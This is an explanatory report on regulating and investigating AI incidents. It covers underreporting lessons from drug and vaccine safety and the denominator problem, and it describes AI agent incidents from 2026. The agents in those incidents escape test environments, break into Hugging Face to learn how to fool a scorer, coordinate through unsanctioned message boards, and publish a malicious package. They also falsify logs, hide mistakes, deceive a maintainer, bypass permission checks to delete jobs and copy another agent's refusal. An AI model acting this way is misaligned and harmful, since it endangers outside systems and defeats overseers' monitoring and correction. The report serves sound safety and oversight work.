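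That is a fair answer for paperwork, but a cap on research or a 20% surcharge needs an estimate of the damage it would prevent. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year is worth it if it removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the safeguard costs a hundred times more than the expected damage it prevents. Nobody can currently measure which probability is closer to the truth, so supporters of heavy standing rules also depend on evidence, in their case a forecast.

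Rules can also become outdated. Karnofsky notes that a company can revise its own policy at any time, whereas every change to a law means a new political fight. He suggests laws that set broad requirements, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. California's plan would leave them to licensed evaluators instead, which seems better, since a company that writes its own test can write an easy one. Even flexible laws can be slow to take effect. Wiblin points out that a law California passes in 2027 would not, by default, apply until January 2028.

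Large firms may benefit if compliance has a fixed cost. A $2 million audit would take 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.4% at SB 53's threshold of $500 million. Exempting small companies solves most of this problem but misses any small company with a dangerous model. Established firms can also gain when the law adopts their existing practices. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

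The hardest part of a standing rule is deciding when it should end. If a government needs no sign of danger to impose a rule, the absence of danger can't show that the rule has become unnecessary, and a long quiet period may even look like proof that it works. A related worry is that process rules will lead to harsher ones. Casper and colleagues point out that people would still have to choose the harsher rules after seeing the evidence, but they say less about how a rule would be relaxed.

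A rule that applies before any danger is detected can include conditions for relaxing it. A standard could lapse after five years unless legislators renewed it, or loosen once evaluators could reliably find hidden aims that researchers had deliberately planted in test models. People could miss or dispute the second condition, just as they could a danger signal, but the safeguard would stay in place until they settled the matter. A safeguard that depends on a danger signal would not take effect if people missed the signal.

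## Are harmful events noticed and reported?

A rule triggered by a danger signal can't work if people don't notice the harm or don't report it. Underreporting is the gap between the events that happen and those that reach a reporting system. Measuring it requires a second, more complete count to compare with the reports, and nobody has one for AI. Medicine has such counts, and doctors in a few countries have reported suspected drug reactions since the 1960s.

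### How much medicine misses

To estimate underreporting, researchers look intensively for adverse drug reactions in a group of patients, then check how many of those reactions reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

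Doctors report serious reactions only a little more reliably. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was still 95% for serious reactions. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that counted 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis over six years. This is a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin comes away from the body. Only 4% of the cases, about 27 patients, reached the national reporting programme. Doctors can hardly overlook this condition, so reporting must have mostly failed later, when they looked for a cause or decided whether to file a report.

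Vaccine reporting in the United States is better, but uneven. Anyone can send a report to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) estimated the share of cases VAERS captured by dividing its reporting rates by rates from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses the medical records of about 10 million people a year. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, VAERS captured between 13% and 76% of cases, depending on the vaccine.

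The lowest of those figures is for ordinary flu vaccine and the highest is for the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. Both are for the same reaction, so doctors were probably more alert to problems with a new vaccine that was in the news. Someone looking only at reports per dose could have concluded that the pandemic vaccine was almost six times as dangerous as the ordinary one, even if the two were equally safe.

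Medical device manufacturers must by law tell the US Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning that a device malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury, but many report late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) describes an analysis of 4.4 million such reports. Manufacturers sent 71% of them on time, but took more than six months after learning of the event to send 9%. Another 15% had missing or invalid dates. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

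Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could fix much of the problem by dealing with a few companies. Such concentration would be a weakness in AI, where a handful of developers run the most powerful models and one slow company could hold back a large share of the evidence. The analysis can't show how many events manufacturers never reported.

### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

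A reporting system can miss most cases and still expose a danger if the harm is unusual enough. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused babies to be born with missing or severely shortened limbs if their mothers took it early in pregnancy. If a hospital would normally see one such birth in 50 years, three in one year would alarm its doctors even if they never heard about cases elsewhere. In 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, and an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, separately connected the injuries to the drug. Its maker withdrew it in West Germany that November, though by then it had been on sale for four years. According to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, the World Health Organization set up its international monitoring programme after this disaster.

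Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the rate of heart attacks. Heart attacks were already common among the older people who took it for arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug or report the case. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart.

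Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004 after the APPROVe trial compared it with a placebo. Patients taking rofecoxib had about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 people per year, compared with about 0.8 for those taking the placebo. A doctor with 100 such patients could not have noticed that difference, but it was detectable in the trial because the trial followed about 2,600 people and assigned the drug at random.

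An AI agent breaking into another company's servers is like the thalidomide case, because the event is unusual enough for a single report to matter. A chatbot slightly raising the rate of depression among its users would be more like the rofecoxib case. Better reporting would help a great deal with the first kind of harm but very little with the second.

### Why people who notice a harm don't report it

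*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies, most of them surveys, of why clinicians don't report these reactions. The table shows some of the reasons.

| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 65 studies that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it, in those studies |
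|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report or how, or thinking that only serious reactions count | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time or motivation, or putting it off | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish, or reporting only when sure | 45% | 27% |
| Belief that it is nearly impossible to know the cause | 34% | 34% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |

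Survey respondents cite fear of blame much less often than lack of knowledge or time as a reason for not reporting. But they may find it easier to say they are busy than to say they are afraid. The surveys probably also missed many of the people who report least, since someone who ignores reporting forms is likely to ignore questionnaires. In one study, only 16% of the people approached replied.

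The review describes most of these attitudes as changeable but found little change since the same group's 2009 review. Training increases reporting, but the effect fades, so the training has to be repeated.

An engineer at an AI company who sees an agent contact an unfamiliar server has reasons not to report it. The most likely explanation is a wrong setting, and a report would mean extra work and perhaps some embarrassment if the cause turned out to be trivial. A law that requires a report only after someone has determined the cause makes this worse, because people who are unsure can tell themselves they have nothing to report yet.

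### What pilots get for reporting

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports of near misses and safety problems. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares it with ten other US systems. It gives people a personal reason to report by shielding them from civil liability and from Federal Aviation Administration penalties, including suspension of a pilot's certificate. The public can read the reports only in anonymised form.

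The FAA started its own reporting scheme in 1975, but NASA took it over the following year because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could ground them. Wei and Heim suggest a similar separation for AI, with one system for learning and another that leads to audits. They also note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, each for a different group such as mechanics or flight attendants, because different people see different problems.

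Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent NASA well over a million reports, which is encouraging, but nobody knows how many near misses they didn't report, so it is hard to say how much the protection achieves. Doctors who report to VAERS are also protected from civil liability, yet the system captured only 13% of anaphylaxis cases after ordinary flu vaccine, so protection from blame is evidently not enough by itself. Pilots have a further incentive because reporting a mistake may spare them a penalty for it, whereas doctors get nothing in return for the time a report takes.

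This difference matters for GovAI's proposed safe harbours for AI companies that report early. These would protect the company, but the first person to notice a problem is usually an employee, who might want protection from the company too. For AI, Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and a voluntary channel for everything else.

### Crashes per mile

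Gailmard and colleagues describe a rule from US road-safety regulators that required developers of automated vehicles to submit crash data within one day. This avoids much of the uncertainty that stops doctors from reporting, since a developer can tell that a car has crashed without knowing whether the software was at fault.

Regulators can also find out how far the cars drove. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls automated vehicles the one area of AI where a count of harms can easily be turned into a rate, by dividing it by a denominator, the amount of use or exposure. If one company's cars had 30 crashes in 10 million miles and another's had 20 in 4 million, the second company had fewer crashes but a higher rate, 5 per million miles against 3. Even this comparison can mislead if one fleet drives on motorways and the other in crowded cities. Comparing either company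 with human drivers is harder still, because people don't report every minor crash.

For most other uses of AI, nobody outside the companies knows how much people use the systems. Santoro points out that if reports of harm double, the systems may be failing more often, people may be using them more, or detection and reporting may have improved. The number of reports is the harm rate multiplied by the amount of use and by the share of harms that people report. Suppose an authority receives 100 reports about a system in the first year and 200 in the second. Every row of the table after the first would produce those 200 reports.

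| What happened | Uses | Share of harms reported | Actual harms | Harms per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, for comparison | 10 million | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| The system became more dangerous | 10 million | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Use doubled | 20 million | 10% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Reporting improved | 10 million | 20% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Use quadrupled and the system became safer | 40 million | 10% | 2,000 | 50 |
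| Use doubled, the system became more dangerous and reporting got worse | 20 million | 5% | 4,000 | 200 |

An authority that saw only the reports might tighten the rules in every case, or in none. To tell the cases apart, it would need to know both the amount of use and the share of harms reported.

People who agree that a harm rate needs a denominator may still disagree about which one to use. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers counting every patient encounter in which the system is active, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, or every output of the system. Suppose a hospital records 50 harms in 5,000 encounters, which involve 20,000 such decisions and a million outputs. The harm rate is then one in 100 encounters, one in 400 decisions or one in 20,000 outputs. The hospital would probably prefer to quote the last figure, while a patient would care most about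 the first.

Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications, but no regulator counts how many hiring decisions AI influences. A rise in discrimination complaints is therefore weak evidence that the software is getting worse.

### What the AI databases can see

Public collections of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage, and some also take reports from volunteers. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than industry or government, and that such databases often lack the details needed to prevent a recurrence.

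Companies have automated monitors, but people made 38.3% of the reports in the cloud-service study that Sidhu and colleagues cite. The problem is worse than this figure suggests, because the study covers only incidents that people or monitors caught. The number that both missed is unknown.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A company could estimate how many incidents went unnoticed in the same way. Suppose its monitors find 120 incidents, its staff and customers find 60, and 40 are on both lists. The monitors found two-thirds of the incidents that people found, so they probably found about two-thirds of all incidents, which makes the total about 180. The two lists together contain 140, so about 40 went unnoticed. This assumes that the lists are independent. If monitors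 and people both tend to miss the less noticeable incidents, the true number is higher. The company would also have to record which incidents both found, and a simple split between incidents found by people and by monitors omits this.

### What companies noticed late in 2026

Signs of the Hugging Face break-in were visible about six weeks beforehand. Lemieux and Abouzeid trace them from 12 May, when an agent in training at OpenAI left a note in an internal software repository asking other agents for a missing file. The agents began using the repository as a message board, and from 26 May they used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour in late May and raised it, but the company responded inadequately. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, but the agents set it up again four days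 later. They broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July.

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but designing a monitor for an attack is easier after the attack has happened.

Hugging Face had a similar problem as the target of an attack. Its security software correctly linked the first signs to a single attack, but it "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the oncall team." This may reflect the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms.

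Anthropic's first scan of old test runs found three intrusions, and a later review found a fourth. The first scan therefore caught at most three-quarters of the cases, even though the people looking already knew what to look for. Anthropic's audit of its models before release had not flagged the behaviour either.

Other problems took days or weeks to surface:

- While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of the model wrote instructions to conceal mistakes into the summaries they would later work from. A monitor that read 20% of the samples caught this six weeks later. A monitor like that has an 89% chance of reading at least one of ten bad samples, but only a 20% chance of reading a bad sample that occurs once.
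- In an Anthropic experiment, one agent declined to do part of its research task, and other agents that read its notes declined too. The usual performance measures looked normal, and staff noticed after three days.
- The research lab Transluce used public records from a web-scanning service to find agents probing data providers for security flaws, as early as March. In one case, minutes after a security service blocked an agent's download from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent probed the site for a flaw and then fetched the same public file from the agency's test server. None of the attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded, and Transluce could tie only some of them to OpenAI.

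In nearly all of these cases, the evidence was stored on a computer before anyone acted on it. People or software failed to pick out the important record from thousands of others, or to persuade someone to respond. This is more hopeful than having no record, but the list includes only problems that people eventually found, so it can't show how often no record exists.

Only one source for the year's incidents included the total number of cases needed to calculate a rate. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate was probably between 5% and 15%. The Institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use.

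Anthropic's four intrusions in more than 140,000 runs give a rate of about one in 35,000, which is less reassuring than it looks because most of those runs probably gave the agent no opening to break in anywhere. When Anthropic recreated the situations behind its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs, and newer models in about 30%. Someone deciding whether to connect such a model to the internet should care much more about the 80% figure, because it reflects what the model tended to do when it had the chance.

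### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Doctors who report drug reactions don't usually work for the drug's manufacturer, whereas AI developers often have to report on themselves. So device manufacturers, with their late reports and missing dates, are probably a better guide than doctors to what AI developers will do.

Unlike a drug, an AI agent can interfere with the evidence against it. In the AI Security Institute's tests, after a software maintainer challenged an agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Medical estimates of underreporting assume that hidden cases resemble the ones that intensive searching finds, which may not be true of agents that conceal what they do.

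Doctors took four years to connect thalidomide with the injuries it caused, and the drug did not change in that time. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so most users may have moved to a model with different faults before enough reports accumulate to show a pattern.

In other respects, AI should be easier to monitor than medicine. A hospital can't rerun a patient's treatment without the drug to see what would have happened, but Anthropic could rerun its tests with small changes. When the test included signs that the attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often. Anthropic could also search transcripts from months earlier, whereas most doctors couldn't reconstruct every conversation they had with patients that long ago.

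Companies also know how much people use their models, because they bill for it. A reporting law could require them to send the number of comparable runs or conversations with each incident, which would take little effort and remove much of the denominator problem. This would work best for agents, since their actions leave logs. Sidhu and colleagues warn that detailed logs of users raise privacy concerns. A conversation log also ends when the user closes the window, so if the advice leads to harm a week later, the company will learn of it only if someone makes the connection and reports it.

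## Can a bug, misuse and misalignment be told apart?

After people report an incident, someone still has to explain it, and the explanation determines whether the remedy is a patch, action against a user, or halting and retraining the model. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a tendency that shows up in one test could appear wherever people use the model. A developer that mistakes misalignment for a bug will repair the test environment and keep selling the model.

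The developer usually makes this judgement first, and correcting a wrong setting costs it far less than withdrawing a leading model.

### Who acted, and why

For agent incidents that became public between February and September 2026, Lemieux and Abouzeid separately rate their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions and their confidence in the reason. Their table has 16 entries, some of which group several related incidents. They have high confidence that an agent acted in 13 entries, but their confidence in the reason is high in only one, medium in seven and low in eight.

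Among the cases reviewed, only one has an explanation rated high-confidence, which requires support from a controlled comparison or an independent source. It covers economic experiments in which pricing agents arrived at prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Researchers can repeat such an experiment and change one condition at a time. By contrast, a model that OpenAI was training uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI knows which model did this, but the explanation for its behavior is still a guess.

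The gap might look different in ordinary use. Most of these incidents happened in training or tests, where a developer ran the agents and could look up which one had acted. Lemieux and Abouzeid also excluded incidents in which a person directed the misuse, so their table can't show how often investigators confuse misuse with the other two causes. Lemieux and Abouzeid use words such as "believed" to report what an agent wrote in its reasoning, without claiming that it has a mind.

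### Three explanations of the Hugging Face break-in

The first explanation of the break-in was misuse. When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, the company knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open one. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had left their test environment, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's logs had not changed in those five days, and the facts that ruled out an outside attacker were in OpenAI's records.

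Commercial AI providers' safety filters had a similar problem. They blocked Hugging Face's staff from using the providers' models to analyse the attack, because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to an open model that they ran themselves.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Investigators agree that the agents were trying to cheat on this test but disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

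In its forensic timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face infers from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a related test.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had better evidence. OpenAI let these three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. According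 to this account, they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, so they could fool it.

This is the more convincing explanation, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. Hugging Face's explanation may still be right about some of the agents. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) lists finding solutions to specific tasks among the other reasons agents gave for joining the attack.

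OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the scorer never made the check the agents were trying to guard against, so their effort gained them nothing. OpenAI tries to explain the model's behavior with four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

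| Account | What the investigators examined | Explanation | What would help prevent a repeat if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Records of the agents' actions | The agents wanted to steal solutions | Keeping solutions where agents can't reach them |
| METR and Redwood | The agents' reasoning and messages | The agents wanted to learn how to fool the scorer | Removing tasks that have no solution |
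| OpenAI | Training and test records | The model had learned to cheat and persist, and the tests lacked the usual safeguards | Retraining the model and monitoring every test |

These explanations are mostly compatible. Hugging Face and METR disagree about what the agents were after, while OpenAI mainly explains how the model came to act that way. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the model reinforced attempts to probe the limits of the test environment, and that these attempts became more common during the run. It says only that this may have contributed to the break-in.

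Wijk and colleagues could not check this claim because the model's training was outside the agreed scope of their investigation. They also could not question the main model involved. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs produced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

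OpenAI also found that the rate at which a model attacks infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. This drop is weak evidence about where the behaviour came from, because missing safeguards can explain why nothing stopped the attacks without explaining why the model attempted them.

### Anthropic's two readings of the same transcripts

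From the start, Anthropic had the transcripts of the three intrusions by its Claude models, yet it changed its explanation of them within six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." The harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that the models mistook real companies for parts of the exercise. It found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and the newest of the three had stopped once it recognized that its target was real.

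By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what Claude believed, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

Investigators re-examined the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The investigators restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript, changed what it could see, and recorded what it did next.

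| Change to the transcript | What Claude Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates | It said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went on acting outside the test environment about as often as before |
| Stated outright that it had reached a live computer on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
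| Reminded it to touch only the systems named in the task, just before its next step | It stopped immediately in 90% of reruns |
| Gave the same reminder three steps earlier | It stopped in 40% of reruns |

If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, evidence against it should have reduced them. The evidence changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. Only an explicit statement stopped the original plan. The model's beliefs may therefore have mattered a little, but it would not stop until it was nearly certain of harm, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

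It calls the other problem biased reasoning. When investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

The newest model's decision to stop its attack, the most reassuring fact in the July report, may have been luck. When investigators reran the model from points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most cases.

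The reruns begin partway through an attack, so the model may just be continuing what it had started. AI systems graded most of the results, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check every grade. But the new explanation is less flattering to Anthropic than the old one, which is some reason to believe it. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Early explanations can also persist in databases. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated entry dated 1 September in its incident monitor, attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. A researcher counting misalignment cases from such entries would miss this one.

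The configuration error was still a cause. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation would have protected outsiders from any model, whereas in Anthropic's replication about 30% of runs were still harmful with a newer model, compared with about 80% with Mythos 5. So the incident was both a bug and a case of misalignment, and fixing either would have helped.

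But a barrier protects outsiders only from tests in that one environment, while correcting the model's tendencies protects people wherever they use it. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

### A test with the internet left on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the connection open in its July test, a cybersecurity challenge in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions, which targeted real people and organisations.

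Lemieux and Abouzeid add the number of runs for each model. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 35 runs. Other models took none in the remaining 44 runs. Since every model faced the same challenge, this suggests that something about Mythos 5 contributed.

However, AISI had misconfigured some prompts, which left some agents reasoning that the task had no solution within its permitted scope. AISI says this doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. It also hadn't specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people.

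AISI could not say when the agent in the most serious case understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed they were part of a fictional test. It called its analysis so far a "mixed picture." The case for misalignment is much stronger if the agent knew it was deceiving a real software maintainer than if it thought the maintainer was fictional. But Anthropic's experience suggests that reading the agent's reasoning won't settle which it believed.

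### Why a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence of motive

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators naturally read it first. It is like a witness statement from someone involved in the events. Anthropic gives several reasons to be careful with it:

- Models don't always write down everything that influences them.
- Their answers depend on who they expect to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to investigators' questions, but in 27% when investigators described the answer as private.
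- Their answers can contradict one another. When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission 56% of the time. It stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.
- Their reasoning can mislead other software. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated.

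Training can make written reasoning even less reliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a finding that strong penalties for reasoning about cheating can lead models to hide the behaviour. A developer that used written reasoning to train away misbehaviour could therefore lose some of its best evidence about later incidents.

A model's written reasoning is still useful evidence. Anthropic says that in practice it trusts this reasoning and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. A statement that counts against the model is probably better evidence than one that excuses it, since the bias Anthropic found was toward excuses. Several agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, which is hard to explain as an innocent mistake.

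METR's account of the break-in also relies on what agents wrote, but it is stronger than Anthropic's July account because the agents' behaviour matched what they wrote. They set up automatic traps to collect information about the scorer, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Agents interested only in their own answers would have had little reason to do that.

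### When a person may have given the order

People directed the AI agents in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, while nobody ordered the attack in the Hugging Face break-in. The agents' commands in two such cases could look much alike, so an investigator needs to know what the people who ran the agents asked for. A single request won't always reveal the purpose, because a careful attacker may hide it by making a series of requests that each look harmless.

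It is harder to find out what an agent was asked to do when the person who gave the instructions is anonymous. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer. The agent's operator was anonymous at first and came forward later. Lemieux and Abouzeid report low confidence both that the agent acted autonomously and about why it acted.

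A website could ban an operator who asked for the post, but if the agent wrote it unprompted, the developer of the underlying model has a problem that may affect everyone who uses the model. The operator's later account can help tell these cases apart, but an operator who ordered an attack has a reason to blame the software, so saved instructions would be much better evidence.

### How to investigate

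*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes looking for a chain of causes, of three kinds, instead of a single cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does.

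In the PyPI incident, the system factor would be whatever in training left Mythos 5 prone to biased reasoning, though Anthropic looked for this and found no single root cause. The contextual factors were the open internet connection, the false statement that there was no connection, and a prompt that didn't say which systems were in scope. The cognitive error was misreading evidence that the internet was real. A developer could act on any of these factors without first deciding which one to call the cause.

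The framework calls for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. With that evidence, an investigation could proceed in five steps:

1. **Preserve the logs where the agent can't change them.** Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made its record show something other than the command that really ran. The cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out more skilful ones.
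2. **Recover every instruction the agent received.** This includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and anything the agent read from web pages or other agents. One agent in the Hugging Face attack paused over whether its next step was allowed, then continued when another agent wrote "GO."
3. **Establish who the user was and what they wanted.** Account records and earlier requests can show whether the harm was the purpose or a surprise. In an internal test, the user is the developer's own staff.
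4. **Rerun the incident with one factor changed.** If the behaviour disappears when investigators correct a misleading instruction, the instruction mattered. They should run the original version many times too, because an agent can behave differently each time.
5. **Put other models in the same situation.** If the environment explained everything, all models would act alike. The gap between 80% and 30% in Anthropic's replication shows that the model matters too.

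The last two steps depend on realistic reruns. The newer Claude models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. The 30% figure might overstate what they would do to real systems. It could also understate this, if a model that suspected a test behaved better than usual.

Comparing models also doesn't identify which difference between them matters. In a narrower comparison, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This supports using such exercises as a remedy, but it doesn't show how the bias arose.

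Few incidents will be studied this closely. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used an estimated $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to study one week of one incident. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Even ordinary mistakes can be hard to trace. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made a ChatGPT model excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the company thought several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, might have combined to cause the problem. Testing the changes one at a time might not have revealed it.

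### An agent that deletes other people's jobs

An Anthropic employee's agent once started several helper agents whose outdated instructions let them bypass permission checks, and one of them deleted other jobs. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the deletion was probably unintentional, but they have low confidence in the cause. Suppose the same thing happens at another company, where the deleted jobs are colleagues' programs on shared machines, and investigators must decide whether the cause was a bug, misuse or misalignment.

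- **Bug:** The old instructions told the helper to clear away its own leftover jobs before starting work. Colleagues' jobs had similar names, so it deleted those too. The company should rewrite the instructions and give jobs distinct names.
- **Misuse:** The employee wanted the machines and told the agent to clear everyone else off them. The company should deal with the employee.
- **Misalignment:** The agent needed more machines to finish an innocent task, recognized that the jobs belonged to other people, and deleted them. The company should stop giving the model permission to delete things anywhere, and retrain it before restoring that permission.

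The deleted jobs look the same whether the cause was a bug, misuse or misalignment. The employee's messages are the easiest evidence to check, and an explicit order would be enough to identify the cause. If there is no order, or the messages are missing, investigators can rerun the task, changing one thing at a time.

| Change in the rerun | If it was a bug | If it was misuse | If it was misalignment |
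|---|---|---|---|
| Show clearly who owns each job | Deletions mostly stop | Deletions continue | Deletions continue |
| Replace the employee's message with a neutral request | Deletions continue | Deletions stop | Deletions continue |
| Give the agent plenty of free machines | Deletions continue | Deletions continue | Deletions mostly stop |
| Restore the permission check | Deletions stop | Deletions stop | Deletions stop, or the agent looks for a way around the check |

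Suppose the agent deletes colleagues' jobs in 12 of 20 reruns of the original situation. It does so in 10 of 20 when the owners' names are showing, a difference that could easily be chance, and in 2 of 20 when plenty of machines are free, which is very unlikely to be chance. These results point to misalignment, because the agent deletes jobs when it needs the machines, even when it could see whose jobs they are. Investigators should still confirm that the names appeared in the text the agent received, since a software fault that left them out would produce the same result.

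Restoring the permission check would probably stop the deletions under all three explanations, so it is the best first step, even though it would do little to identify the cause. The company can do it the same day, before anyone knows whether to rewrite instructions, discipline an employee or retrain a model. Similarly, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and published its revised explanation nearly seven weeks later.

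## What if several interacting systems cause the harm together?

In the example of the deleted jobs, investigators looked for the cause in one agent, its instructions or its user, but harm can also come from the interaction between two systems that each work as their makers intended. Suppose two driverless cars are side by side when an ambulance comes up behind them. The car on the left was trained in a country where drivers pull over to the right, and the car on the right in one where they pull over to the left. They steer into each other's path and block the road, though each would have responded correctly in the country where it was trained.

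*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts harms from interacting systems into miscoordination, where systems with compatible goals fail to act together; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where they cooperate at other people's expense. Its case studies of failed coordination include driving.

A report form with one field for "the system at fault" doesn't work when several systems cause the harm together. If two self-driving cars cause harm together, the developer of whichever car the reporter names will test it and find that it meets its specification. If both developers file reports, a database will show two unrelated malfunctions. CSET warns that safety work focused only on models could neglect harms that come from how people integrate a system into its surroundings. A better form would have fields for which systems took part, what each received from the others, and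 who controls the place where they interacted.

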